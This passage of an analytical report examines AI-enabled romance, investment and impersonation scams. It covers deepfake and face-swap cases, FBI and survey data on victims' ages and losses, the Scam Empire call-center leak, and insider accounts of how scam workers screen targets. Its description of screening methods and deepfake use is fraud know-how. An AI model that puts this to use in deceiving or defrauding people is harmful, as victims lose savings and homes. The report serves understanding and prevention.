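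Her messages show unusually clearly what he knew and when. In one that Michael Fairman TV (2025) reproduces, she reminded him that he had once suggested selling her condominium and she had refused, but wrote that now she didn't care. He replied that he supported her if a sale would give them a fresh start. So he had known about the property for some time, had accepted her refusal, and was still in touch with her when she changed her mind. A distress caller can't wait like that, because his victim may reach the real relative at any moment.

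Ruvalcaba sold the condominium for $350,000. She was about to send $70,000 of the proceeds when her daughter, Vivian, found out and stopped her. The AI Incident Database's title for the case includes the full sale price in her losses, but her reported payments to the scammer total about $81,000. She did lose her home, and the family has sued to reverse the sale. The buyers' lawyer disputes the claim that she was unable to enter into the contract. A woman who was deceived for a year by a Jon Bon Jovi impersonator almost lost her house too, according to TechRadar's *She thought she was dating Jon Bon Jovi*. A home is often a person's most valuable asset, and a scammer who talks with someone for months will probably learn about it.

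Ozebek (2025), in *Woman conned out of life savings by scammers using AI*, interviewed Vivian Ruvalcaba, who had saved one of the videos. According to a summary of Ozebek's report on the news site Briefly, AI experts judged that the clip was probably made with software that cloned Burton's face and voice. The American distress cases lack such an examination of an actual recording. Unlike the Musk and Carney videos, which scammers showed to everyone in the same form, this clip opens by greeting Abigail by name. Somebody made it for her after she had shown that she was worth the effort.

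Burton said he knew of hundreds of people who had lost money to scammers impersonating him, according to Soap Central's *General Hospital star Steve Burton speaks out after fans duped*. He didn't say how many of them had seen an AI-generated video, and many impostors use only stolen photographs. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (November 2026) describes a man named Hunter, whose real photos scammers had used in hundreds of fake profiles for more than eight years.

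### False faces on video calls

Stolen photographs are not enough when a victim asks for a video call. The scammer posing as Pitt avoided Anne's calls altogether, but one who approached a Filipino domestic worker did appear on camera. Geo News' *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026) carries the news agency AFP's account of her case. The woman, whom AFP calls Maria, met a man on a dating site who claimed to be Prince Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai. They moved to a messaging app, where he wrote to her even while she slept.

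Maria paid him 100,000 pesos ($1,625), a year's savings, supposedly for a marriage certificate and a "royal membership card" that would help her get a job in Dubai. He may have based the job offer on what she had told him about her work, but AFP does not report what she told him, and he may have promised jobs to every woman he met. He then wanted another 60,000 pesos for a hotel room where they would meet. She looked closely at his Facebook page, saw that the account was based in Nigeria, and broke off contact.

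AFP's journalists saw a recording of one of the calls. The prince's face looked lifelike but flickered, and his lips matched the words, though the voice was not his. That combination is hard to explain without some kind of synthetic video, but AFP couldn't establish which tools the scammer had used. The lines it quotes from the call ("Hello beloved", and thanks for her love and support) could have come from a clip prepared in advance, so they don't prove that the scammer was altering his face live.

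Police in Hong Kong have better evidence of live face-swapping. On October 9, 2024, they raided a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit in Hung Hom and arrested 27 people, according to CryptoPotato's *Hong Kong Police Bust Deepfake Romance Crypto Scam*. The 21 men and six women, aged 21 to 34 and mostly well educated, faced charges including conspiracy to defraud, CTV News reported. The police said the group had deceived men from places including Taiwan, Singapore and India. RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024) puts the losses at more than HK$360 million (about US$46 million) and reports that the group had been active for over a year.

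Members of a Hong Kong crime ring posed as women and contacted men through social media. Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) reports that they used software to alter their faces and voices, including in live video calls. Once a man trusted his supposed girlfriend, they led him to a fake cryptocurrency platform. Six of those arrested were university graduates whom the group had allegedly recruited to set up such platforms, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. The group also had training manuals, in Chinese and English, on how to build a false romance.

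The police had the suspects and their workplace, so their finding on AI is stronger than anything in the cases of Anne or Skene, although their account dates from the arrests, when no court had tested it. The finding covers the group as a whole and doesn't show what any one victim had revealed before he saw a face on the screen, or whether he would have paid without seeing it. Live calls take up an operator's time, so such a group would have reason to reserve them for the men who seemed most likely to pay.

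### What the scammers knew, and when

The caller who targeted Gary Schildhorn opened with his son's name. The false Pitt and the advertisers did not need such details in advance, because they could start from the victim's reply. In the last month of Ruvalcaba's messages, the scammer knows about her home and her hopes for the future. He could have researched her before he first wrote, or he could have known nothing about her in October and learned these things from her afterwards. The messages fit both explanations equally well, but someone who read only that last month could easily miss the second.

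The scammers did choose whom to impersonate before contact. A video of Mark Carney is of little use outside Canada. Belgian police's *The "Love Scammers" have already caused millions of euros to be lost* mentions two victims of scammers posing as singers known to French speakers. A Quebecer lost about €245,000 to a false Lara Fabian, and a false Pierre Garnier deceived a Belgian woman in her seventies. The Hong Kong group posed as women, and its victims were men. Choosing a famous person or a type of companion narrows the audience to people who might care, without identifying anyone in it. For advertisements, the platform's software narrows the audience further.

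In the case of the false prince of Dubai, AFP found several Facebook groups in his name, some with thousands of followers, that invited users to chat with him on WhatsApp or Telegram. Some commenters warned that the posts were a scam, and many others left hearts and blowing-kiss emojis. Before writing to anyone, a scammer can read those comments to see who is skeptical and who might welcome a message.

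Beauchamp and Skene were in their eighties and Ruvalcaba was 66, but their ages are not evidence that scammers targeted older people. Reporters look for large losses, and a person who can lose $690,000 usually has a retirement account or a home.

In these cases, scammers reportedly used AI to attract victims or to convince them that a person was real. Nobody has reported that an AI system decided which victims to pursue. Scammers may well use AI for that, since an LLM can easily summarize a chat log. But victims couldn't tell if they did, and the accounts of individual cases come mostly from victims and their families.

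### Approaches after the fraud came to light

Most of the further demands in these cases were part of the original fraud. Maria's scammer, for example, asked for the hotel money while she still believed in him. The fake FBI agent who approached Anne was different, because he appeared when the romance was already falling apart and gave her someone new to trust. Whoever invented him must have known about the first fraud, and was probably one of the same scammers or someone they had passed her details to.

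Scammers can also use ads to reach people who have already been scammed. AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026) reports that on October 23, 2026, the Singapore police warned of a surge in Facebook ads in which AI-generated police officers promoted services for recovering money lost to scams. The advertisers don't need a list of victims, because few people would click on such an ad unless they, or someone close to them, had already lost money.

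## Complaint figures and surveys on who is affected

Complaint figures and surveys cover far more people than news reports do. Reporters pick out large losses and victims who are willing to talk, so their stories can't show how many people lose money to AI-enabled scams or who they usually are. Complaint figures include only people who came forward, while surveys can also reach victims who never told any authority. The two seem to contradict each other about age, because people over 60 account for a large share of the losses in complaints, but a large American survey from 2026 found that they fall victim about as often as everyone else.

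### AI in complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million. That was 2.2 percent of the roughly one million complaints that year and 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses. Because there is no earlier count, these figures can't show whether AI-enabled scams are becoming more common.

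Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses across 4,356 complaints, or about $145,000 per complaint. Steve Beauchamp lost his retirement savings to this kind of fraud after watching a fake video of Elon Musk.

Distress scams get much of the publicity but account for little of the total loss. The FBI puts losses to them at just over $5 million and doesn't make clear whether all of that involved AI. Even if it did, it would be less than 1 percent of the AI-related losses. Many families could still have paid. If each had lost $5,400, as Deborah Del Mastro and her husband did, $5 million would represent more than 900 families.

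The breakdown by type of crime is incomplete. The FBI says it assigns each complaint exactly one type, but the types listed for AI add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses. About 8,900 complaints, 40 percent of the total, are missing. They involved relatively little money, so investment fraud makes up between 71 and 81 percent of AI-related losses, depending on which types of crime the missing complaints belong to.

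Some of the complaints aren't about scams against individuals. They include 1,764 cases of extortion, 763 of harassment or stalking, and 135 of a fraud that mostly targets companies, in which criminals use a false or hijacked email account to redirect payments.

### What makes a complaint AI-related

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, and doesn't require evidence that the scammer used any. The count therefore depends on whether victims noticed or suspected AI and mentioned it.

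This rule misses victims who never suspected AI. Someone who spent months writing to a fake girlfriend can't know whether the other person was polishing the messages with ChatGPT, as the workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues did every day. It also misses victims who suspected AI but didn't mention it because the lost money seemed more important.

Other complaints are wrongly labeled as AI-related. A victim may have mistaken a human voice for a clone, or may mention AI because the scammer claimed to be selling it. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a congressional committee, describes lawsuits against companies that misrepresented how much their AI products could help customers earn. Someone who paid for worthless "AI trading software" would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if the fraudster had written every message by hand. Most of the AI-related losses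 come from investment fraud, so such cases could make up a good part of the $893 million, but the FBI doesn't estimate how many there are.

The FBI stresses that its figures undercount AI's role. It compares the $632 million with the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud of all kinds, and concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would be just as wide if most investment scammers hadn't used AI.

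### Complaints and losses by age

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints, or 14 percent, but lost $352 million, or 39 percent of the total. They lost about $112,000 per complaint, compared with $28,000 for everyone else.

"Everyone else" includes people whose age is unknown, because complainants don't have to give it. The FBI doesn't say how many AI-related complaints lack an age. Across all complaints, the age groups add up to 789,768, leaving about 219,000 (22 percent) without an age. For what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud, a category closer to scams, 16 percent lack one. If the share for AI-related complaints is similar to either of these, people over 60 filed 17 or 18 percent of the AI-related complaints that included an age.

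The table shows the share that came from people aged 60 and over. The last column leaves out complaints without an age.

| 2025 complaints to the FBI | Share from people 60 and over | Share where age is known |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints | 14% | not published |
| AI-related losses | 39% | not published |
| Cyber-enabled fraud complaints | 24% | 29% |
| All complaints | 20% | 25% |
| All losses | 37% | 46% |

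For comparison, 31 percent of the people in a February poll by AP-NORC (2026) were 60 or older. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, weights its samples to match American adults. Older people's share of online fraud complaints is therefore about the same as their share of the adult population, and their share of AI-related complaints is far lower.

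Older people may be less likely to suspect AI when something sounds or looks wrong. The mix of crimes probably also matters, because the AI-related complaints include a good deal of extortion, which younger people report more. Across all extortion complaints, with or without AI, people in their twenties filed about 27,000 and people over 60 filed about 9,000.

Losses also rise with age in investment fraud generally, not only in cases involving AI. The average loss per complaint was about $27,000 for people in their twenties, $51,000 for those in their thirties, $84,000 in their forties, $137,000 in their fifties and $208,000 at 60 and over. If the main cause were a decline in judgment late in life, the averages should be fairly flat until then. The steady rise from the twenties onward looks more like the growth of savings, though older victims may also keep paying for longer.

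### The Gallup survey

For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup worked with the Stop Scams Alliance to survey 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. Banks, AT&T, Meta and others paid for the survey. Gallup drew the respondents from a panel it recruits at random and asked whether a scammer had deceived them or anyone in their household into losing money in 2025. Six percent had lost money themselves, which would be about 15 million people. Another 4 percent said it had happened to someone they lived with.

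*Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) shows that the share of adults who lost money to a scam that year didn't differ by age but did differ by education and ethnicity. Seven percent of adults without a bachelor's degree had lost money, compared with 4 percent of those with one. The rate was 9 percent for Hispanic adults, 8 percent for Black adults and 5 percent for white adults. People in poorer households also reported more scams. However, Gallup warns that demographics generally predict victims poorly.

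Six percent of 5,173 is only about 300 victims. With so few, the survey could easily miss a difference of one percentage point between age groups, so Gallup's result rules out only a large difference.

In the survey's 472 households with a victim, 12 percent of respondents (fewer than 60 people) said that the scam had included AI or a deepfake. That is too few to compare age groups with any confidence. The finding that age makes no difference therefore applies to scams overall, most of which involved no AI as far as the victims knew.

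AI was still far more common in Gallup's survey than in the FBI's complaints, at 12 percent against 2.2 percent, probably in part because Gallup asked about AI directly, whereas the FBI relies on references in the complaint. Twelve percent of 15 million victims would be 1.8 million people, or about 80 for every AI-related complaint. The comparison is rough because Gallup's 12 percent includes scams against other household members, and respondents described only the most expensive scam of the year. Even if the ratio is several times too high, the people who complained to the FBI about AI are a small minority of those who believe they encountered it.

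### Why complaints and surveys differ on age

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing numbers of victims with dollar losses. Gallup's age comparison counts each victim equally, whether they lost $60 or, like Beauchamp, more than $690,000. In a total of losses, Beauchamp's adds as much as 1,380 losses of $500, the median in the survey. Older people can therefore be about as likely as others to fall victim and still account for nearly half of the losses where age is known. The FBI's figures for online fraud roughly agree with Gallup's when measured by number of complaints.

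People are also more likely to report large losses. In Gallup's survey, victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about 3 percent of scams that cost less than $125, 11 percent of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20 percent of those that cost $2,000 or more. If older victims lose more, they will make up a larger share of federal complaints than of all victims.

The effect is fairly small. If 300 of 1,000 older victims and 100 of 1,000 younger victims lost at least $2,000, and the rest lost between $125 and $1,999, then at Gallup's rates 137 older and 119 younger victims would report to a federal agency. The reports would include 15 percent more older victims than younger ones, although the two groups were the same size.

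The FBI defines the complainant as the person who files the complaint, so when a daughter reports a scam against her mother, the recorded age may be the daughter's. This would undercount older victims, perhaps more so in AI-related cases if younger relatives are the ones who mention deepfakes.

Complaint figures and surveys both leave out victims who still believe in the scam. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent didn't know they were being scammed. If Gallup had surveyed those people a week earlier, they might have reported a successful investment. Because such frauds cause some of the largest losses, omitting them understates total losses more than the number of victims.

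The Australian figures don't quite match Gallup's result, because people aged 15 to 24 had a lower victimization rate than the population as a whole. But the Australian Bureau of Statistics defines victims more broadly than Gallup does, and its youngest group includes teenagers whom Gallup didn't survey, so the two countries may differ less than these rates suggest.

The FBI's figures are of little use for other countries, because people who complain to a foreign police force about a scam are too unusual a group to represent their country. In 2025 the FBI received complaints from more than 200 countries, including 7,479 from Canada, 4,106 from the United Kingdom and 2,069 from Australia, where there had been an estimated 552,000 victims in a single year.

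### Estimates of what goes unreported

Reporting rates depend heavily on which body a survey asks about. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 79 percent of scams to somebody, most often a bank, but only 13 percent to the FTC or federal law enforcement. In the AP-NORC poll, 58 percent of victims had told their bank or card company and 15 percent had told federal law enforcement. The FTC cites an older study in which just 4.8 percent complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Gallup found that three-quarters of victims who reported to nobody thought a report wouldn't get their money back.

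The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Adding this to the FBI's $20.9 billion would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's center. Reported losses can also be too high. The FBI's $1.4 billion for recovery scams, for instance, may include what victims lost in the earlier fraud.

Three organizations have estimated the full cost, with very different results. Gallup multiplied the share of adults who lost money (5.8 percent) by the adult population and the average loss ($4,371), which gives about $68 billion for 2025. The average comes from about 300 people's answers, so a few very large losses can change it substantially. Gallup's range for the total is $33 billion to $114 billion.

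The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) arrives at $148.2 billion by multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1. The advocacy group based the multiplier on a 2017 government survey in which about 14 percent of fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. The method assumes that victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do, and Gallup's figures suggest that they lose much less. But many victims who go to the local police never file with the FBI's center, which would make the estimate too low. The group also applies the multiplier to AI-related losses and gets $6.3 billion. This estimate is even less reliable, because the multiplier can't correct for people who complained without knowing that the scammer had used AI, or who mentioned AI by mistake.

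The FTC has the highest estimate, that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Its upper estimate for people aged 60 and over is $81.5 billion, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Older people reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, up from about $600 million in 2020, the FTC found. If both estimates cover the same year, older people suffered about 42 percent of the estimated losses but only about a fifth of the reported ones. Their share of the total therefore depends partly on assumptions about people who reported nothing.

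### Whom scammers contact

People over 60 filed more complaints to the FBI than any other age group, and on that basis the Consumer Federation of America calls them the "largest targeted demographic". But this group includes everyone from 60 upward, nearly a third of adults, while the FBI's other adult groups each cover ten years. More importantly, complaints don't show how many other people the same scammers called without success.

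Surveys of who encounters scam attempts show more directly whom scammers target. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that people aged 60 and over were more likely than younger adults to encounter attempts every day. Among people who had encountered any, 21 percent of the older group reported someone impersonating a friend or relative, compared with 6 percent of those under 30. Older people were also more likely to report attempts involving tech support (50 percent versus 30 percent) and investments or business opportunities (43 percent versus 28 percent).

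If older people receive more scam attempts but lose money no more often, each attempt must succeed less often with them. That would contradict the common belief that older people are more gullible. However, the inference combines two surveys that asked different questions, and both relied on people to recognize an attempt. Someone who has read many warnings may notice more scams than someone else who receives the same number. A 25-year-old who hears "Grandma, I need help" may take it for a wrong number and forget it, while a grandmother may remember the call for years.

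Small differences in wording also affect survey results. Gallup found that 41 percent of adults encountered scam attempts daily, while AP-NORC found 58 percent a few weeks later. AP-NORC asked one general question that included suspicious advertisements, whereas Gallup asked about each channel separately and only about attempts in which the person lost nothing. Neither survey measured how many attempts scammers made. Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025), which asked about online scams and attacks more broadly, found that 73 percent of adults had experienced at least one and that they were common in every age group.

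People tend to encounter scams on the platforms where they spend their time. In the AP-NORC poll, 49 percent of older people who had encountered scam attempts had seen them on Facebook, compared with 25 percent of those under 30. On Instagram, the figures were 12 percent for older people and 27 percent for those under 30. A scammer who advertises on Facebook may therefore reach an older audience without deliberately targeting one.

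Some victims approach the scammer themselves. In Gallup's survey, 17 percent of scams began when the victim was buying something on a website, slightly more than the 15 percent that began with a phone call. One woman who had searched for airline tickets told the interviewers, "I went looking for the scam." People with little money may search more often for cheap goods, rentals or work, and Gallup's interviews include several victims of false job offers and rental listings. This could explain part of the higher rate among poorer people even if scammers don't single them out, and a scammer who wanted large sums would have little reason to do so.

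## Leaked files and insider testimony on whom scammers pursue

People whom a scammer drops after one conversation lose nothing and rarely report it, so complaint figures and surveys can't show how scammers sort the people who answer them. That evidence has to come from inside the operations. An anonymous source has leaked the internal files of two groups of call centers that sold fake investments, and researchers have interviewed people who worked in romance-baiting compounds. In both businesses, workers asked new contacts about money early on and tended to drop those who seemed to have little of it.

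### The Scam Empire leak

The source gave 1.9 terabytes of call-center files to Swedish Television. The broadcaster investigated them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and about 30 other news organizations. They published their findings as Scam Empire in March 2025. Qurium, a digital forensics group that worked on the investigation, writes in its *Scam Empire FAQ* that the source wanted to end scammers' impunity.

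The smaller of the two groups, A.K. Group, employed about 85 people in Tbilisi, Georgia. The larger one had at least 480 staff and had run offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. *Scam Empire*, Cavaglieri's summary for the British consumer organization Which?, counts 32,934 victims in 33 countries and losses of at least $275 million, an average of about $8,350 per victim.

The victims who talked to journalists had lost far more than the average victim in the files. *Scam empire*, the European Press Prize's copy of OCCRP's main story, reports that journalists reached 182 people named in the files and that 166 of them said they had been scammed. Together they had lost more than $21 million, an average of at least $126,000 each, which is about 15 times the average in the files. The FAQ gives slightly different counts, which would put the interviewees' average nearer $100,000.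 Either way, the call centers' own records are a better guide to the typical victim than the interviews.

The files have gaps too. The 20,000 hours of recorded calls come from the Georgian group, while the larger group's files include only several hundred calls, so most of the evidence of how agents talked to people comes from the smaller group. The source may also have left things out. Reporters couldn't listen to everything, and they used AI to transcribe, translate and analyze the recordings, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Scam Empire* page. AI mistakes could have hidden some relevant calls, though reporters could replay any call they wanted to quote.

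### What the agents asked

People filled in a form behind an advertisement, and marketing firms then sold their details to the call centers. An agent phoned within a day, sometimes within minutes. This first agent tried to find out the person's age, occupation, salary, nationality, investment goal and trading experience, according to Qurium's *The Milking*, which draws on training manuals and several hundred calls. The agent also collected identity documents and helped the person make a first deposit of about $250.

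The answers went into a customer database. One agent's notes describe a single, 63-year-old Canadian man who owned a company, earned more than C$150,000 a year and had never traded. He liked what he believed was Elon Musk's new trading system and would invest more if it worked.

A real broker would ask many of the same questions, so the questions alone don't prove that agents were screening people. How agents responded to the answers is better evidence. One agent quickly dropped a woman of 21, while others kept pursuing people over 80. Qurium assumes that the young woman seemed unlikely to have money, which is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single case, and Qurium doesn't cite a written rule about age. The agents did have a financial motive to be selective, because their bonuses depended on how much money they extracted. The most successful made over $20,000 in some months, in a country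 where the average monthly income is about $750.

Qurium had the impression that the average victim was a man over 50. Agents may have preferred such men, or such men may have been the ones who answered the advertisements. The files might show which explanation is right, because agents asked people their age before anyone had paid. Qurium doesn't publish a comparison of the ages of those who paid and those who didn't, which would show whether older people were more likely to pay once an agent had called.

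Under the clearest screening rule, agents avoided citizens of the United States, Israel, Russia and Germany, among others, and asked people whether they had a second nationality. Qurium thinks the groups feared lawsuits in the United States, Israel and Germany. German prosecutors do take an interest in such call centers. One from Bavaria who specializes in cybercrime told reporters how well organized the centers are.

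The rule may have been looser in practice. The Georgian group had German-speaking and Russian-speaking desks, according to the FAQ. These may have called Austrians, Swiss people and Russian speakers outside Russia, but the FAQ doesn't list whom they called. Qurium also says that call centers tended not to scam people in the country they worked from, but the larger group had an office in Spain, one of the countries where most of its victims lived.

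The FBI and Gallup figures cover Americans, whom these call centers mostly avoided. Other groups did target Americans, including Steve Beauchamp, the retiree who saw a fake Musk video. He first deposited $248, almost exactly the standard deposit in the leaked files.

The Georgian group also seems to have concentrated on a few countries. The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025) reports that the group recorded over a million calls between May 2022 and February 2025. Just over 11,000 of them, about 1 percent, went to Irish numbers, which made Ireland the tenth most-called country. Even if 20 more countries had each received nearly as many calls as Ireland, the top nine would still account for about three-quarters of the total. Someone's chance of getting a call therefore depended heavily on where they lived.

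### One registrant in fourteen

Qurium reported that 7 percent of the people who registered on one of the fake platforms made a first deposit. If that rate applied to both groups, their roughly 33,000 victims came from about 470,000 people who had left their contact details. These people had already responded to an offer, so the rate among everyone who saw an advertisement must have been much lower.

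The figure doesn't show how selective the agents were, because it also depends on how many of the people they called refused to pay. Suppose 1,000 people registered and 70 paid. If the agents dropped 300 for having too little money, 10 percent of the rest paid. If they dropped only 30, about 7 percent did. Qurium doesn't report how many people the agents turned away, so the agents may have screened strictly, or they may have tried almost everybody and been refused by most.

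The length of the calls suggests that many people dropped out on their own. If the million calls and the 20,000 hours describe the same recordings, the average call lasted little more than a minute. That average includes long conversations with people who were already paying, so a typical call must have been shorter. Many probably reached a voicemail or someone who hung up. An agent can't ask about age, work and salary in that time, so in most calls agents had hardly any information for choosing whom to pursue.

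### People the agents kept

The "conversion" department, staffed mostly by new recruits, passed anyone who made a first deposit to a more experienced "retention" agent. As in Beauchamp's case, the small deposit showed that the person could and would pay.

Retention agents kept track of each victim's family, work and hobbies. They also persuaded victims to install remote-access software, supposedly to help them use the trading platform. Reporters often saw this software open in the agents' screen recordings. As victims moved between the platform and their online bank, the agents could see how much money the victims had.

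Having little money didn't always protect people. Annika Gustafson, a retired Swedish journalist in her late sixties, answered a Facebook advertisement in October 2023 because she couldn't afford dental work. Her retention agent, "Anthony Adams", later asked her for $2,500 when she had about $650 available. She agreed, and the call center recorded the payment. He then proposed a larger investment and helped her apply for one loan after another, until a Swedish lender gave her the equivalent of about €9,000. She lost all her savings within five months. She would have seemed a poor prospect when the first agent asked about her income, but she could still borrow, and she trusted Adams. The agents may have cared more about how much people could raise than how much they owned, or their screening may have been careless.

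Agents also continued with people who had stopped believing them. One agent wrote in the database that a victim knew she was a scammer, then passed him to a colleague. When a middle-aged Canadian refused to invest any more, a team leader suggested that he might open up to a woman. Unlike someone who doubts the first call, a doubter who has already paid several thousand dollars may pay again, and trying a different voice takes the call center very little effort. Some victims later heard from the center's own "recovery department", which offered to get their money back.

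### Screening in the romance-baiting compounds

Call-center agents phoned people who had asked about an investment, while workers in romance-baiting compounds write to strangers unprompted and chat with them for weeks. A badly chosen target therefore takes up much more of a compound worker's time, which makes early screening more valuable.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, who described how this was done. Low-level scammers made up 115 of them, and most of these were survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers recruited through aid groups, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region, and spoke only to people who were safe and well enough to take part. They also interviewed five victims from a Chinese support group.

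One trafficked worker from a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, described having to collect details about each target in the first few conversations, including age, job, family, investments, city, hobbies and daily schedule. The team, rather than the worker alone, used this information to decide whether to continue, and labeled the target accordingly.

According to Gressel and colleagues, workers decided whether to pursue someone based on the person's financial capacity and openness to manipulation. They judged financial capacity from occupation, lifestyle or assets. Signs of openness to manipulation included loneliness, eagerness for contact, quick replies and little skepticism. Workers dropped people who had little money or persistent doubts, seldom replied, or didn't warm to them.

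The researchers don't report how much money was enough or what share of people the workers dropped. The workers' accounts clearly support the part about money and personal details, but the passage on openness to manipulation cites an earlier academic study of romance-baiting, so it is unclear how much of the description comes from the interviews. The interviews also don't test whether workers could recognize a lonely or trusting person from a few days of messages.

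One of the five victims, a partial exception to the rule about doubters, had long refused to invest and had told the scammer that it seemed risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologized for causing any discomfort, and then suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account instead. The scammer may have persisted because the victim kept replying, which the workers consider a good sign even when the replies are skeptical. A support group for victims can't show how often scammers persist with doubters, because people whom scammers dropped have no reason to join.

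### Who does the sorting

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff (about 260 people) contacted strangers and built their trust. The other 40 or so included managers, money launderers, technicians and the senior operators who took the money. The researchers based these figures on staffing data confirmed by personnel staff and on floor plans drawn by trafficking victims. Their summary applies the 87 percent to romance-baiting labor in general, but data from one division isn't enough to support that. Splitting the work between workers does seem to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

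These proportions help explain the screening. If nearly nine-tenths of the staff work on conversations that haven't yet brought in money, dropping an unpromising contact frees time for another. New recruits in the call centers spent minutes rather than weeks on each person, so they could try more doubtful cases.

The low-level workers are good witnesses to the early sorting because they did it themselves, but they know less about what came later. One said that another team took over the account once the relationship was stable, and reported not knowing how that team took the money. Such a worker can describe the people the compound wanted but may not know which of them paid.

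The interviews have other weaknesses. Survivors who worked under threat may emphasize how much their bosses decided, whether because it was true, because the memory is painful or because they fear prosecution. To protect the people they spoke to, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, so outsiders can't check the wording. Two researchers who sorted the same interviews into themes largely agreed, but this only shows that they read their notes in a similar way. The sample probably includes few workers who stayed in the compounds by choice and had no contact with aid groups.

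Even so, the interviews and the leak both describe early questions about age, work and investing experience. The call-center agents didn't know that a stranger would read their notes, and the trafficked workers had no obvious reason to invent the questions they had to ask. The two sources also come from different businesses on different continents, so it is unlikely that one source's bias produced the whole pattern.

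### What AI did for the workers

From late 2024 on, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. At least three-quarters also reported face-swapping for short video calls. Fewer than 35 percent reported trials of automation, such as varying the first greeting or having one worker keep several chats going at once.

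None of these uses involves choosing a victim. Some workers said that bots sent the first greetings and people took over when someone replied. This selects anyone who replies, as would a greeting that a person copied and pasted. The insiders didn't report any operation in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Falling prices may have changed that since the interviews ended in 2025.

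Gressel and colleagues call full automation inevitable, and they ran a week-long experiment in which volunteers chatted with an AI and a human partner. Because they expect automation, they might pay too much attention to signs of it, so it is more telling that they found no automated selection of victims. However, their table of AI uses gives representative examples and may leave out rarer ones.

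The call centers in the leaked files used AI in other ways. According to Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire*, the larger group had an outside AI service monitor its phone calls. Managers also assessed agents' language skills, sales pitches and pushiness, so the service may have been used to supervise staff. Software that analyzes calls could also pick out promising victims, but Qurium doesn't report that anyone used it for this. Some agents sent victims fake passports with AI-generated photographs.

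AI was also part of the sales pitch. An agent told one hesitant woman that an "AI-based system" would trade for her automatically. Claims like this can lead victims to mention AI in their complaints.

### What OpenAI saw in its own accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT users probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city near the Thai border. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police officers demanding fines. They used ChatGPT to create characters, write and translate messages, and make images of forged passports and legal notices.

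The gang also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and to translate messages between staff. It evidently trusted ChatGPT with sensitive business, so secrecy alone probably wouldn't have stopped the gang from asking which targets to pursue. OpenAI doesn't describe any such request. It says the scammers researched dating profiles, but they did this to make their own characters more convincing.

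OpenAI notes that organized groups rarely keep to one kind of scam and use whatever story they think will work. A group with several scams may therefore not need to drop a person who is wrong for one of them, since someone with no interest in romance might still pay an invented fine. OpenAI doesn't say whether this network moved individual people between scams. If it did, part of its sorting was choosing a story for each person.

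The report is OpenAI's own summary, and the company has an interest in showing that it catches abusers. Readers can't examine the conversations or tell what OpenAI left out. The investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, so the network had already attracted attention elsewhere, and more careful groups may operate differently. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it couldn't verify the losses they mentioned. It also can't see what they did with other companies' models or with models running on their own computers, so the findings may not hold for scammers who use Anthropic's or Google's models.

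The romance-baiting network in an earlier OpenAI report looked specifically for American men in medical professions. That doesn't show whether a person or a model came up with the idea, since a scammer could easily guess without AI that doctors have money.

### What members of cybercrime forums say

Public cybercrime forums offer a view of smaller operators. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related words. They read about 3,200 of these closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read another 575. Much of the material had little to do with AI crime, because the search included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

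The researchers found that despite great interest in AI, adoption was patchy and mostly ineffective. Members used it to write spam websites, run social media bots and help with ordinary programming. When they discussed voice cloning and deepfakes in fraud, they were mostly speculating or talking about news reports. The exceptions were some romance scams and a related trade in which people pose as someone else to sell sexual chats and images. There, some members tried to use AI to talk to more people at once, while others used it to hold fewer, more convincing conversations.

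One seller of such content described answering messages with a cloned voice, making a personalized photograph for people who asked for more proof, and reserving live deepfake video for "very specific cases". This is one anonymous person's boast and may be exaggerated, but it fits what one would expect if live video takes more work than a voice message. In this account the seller, not the AI, decided who saw the video, based on the customer's doubts and whether answering them was worth the trouble.

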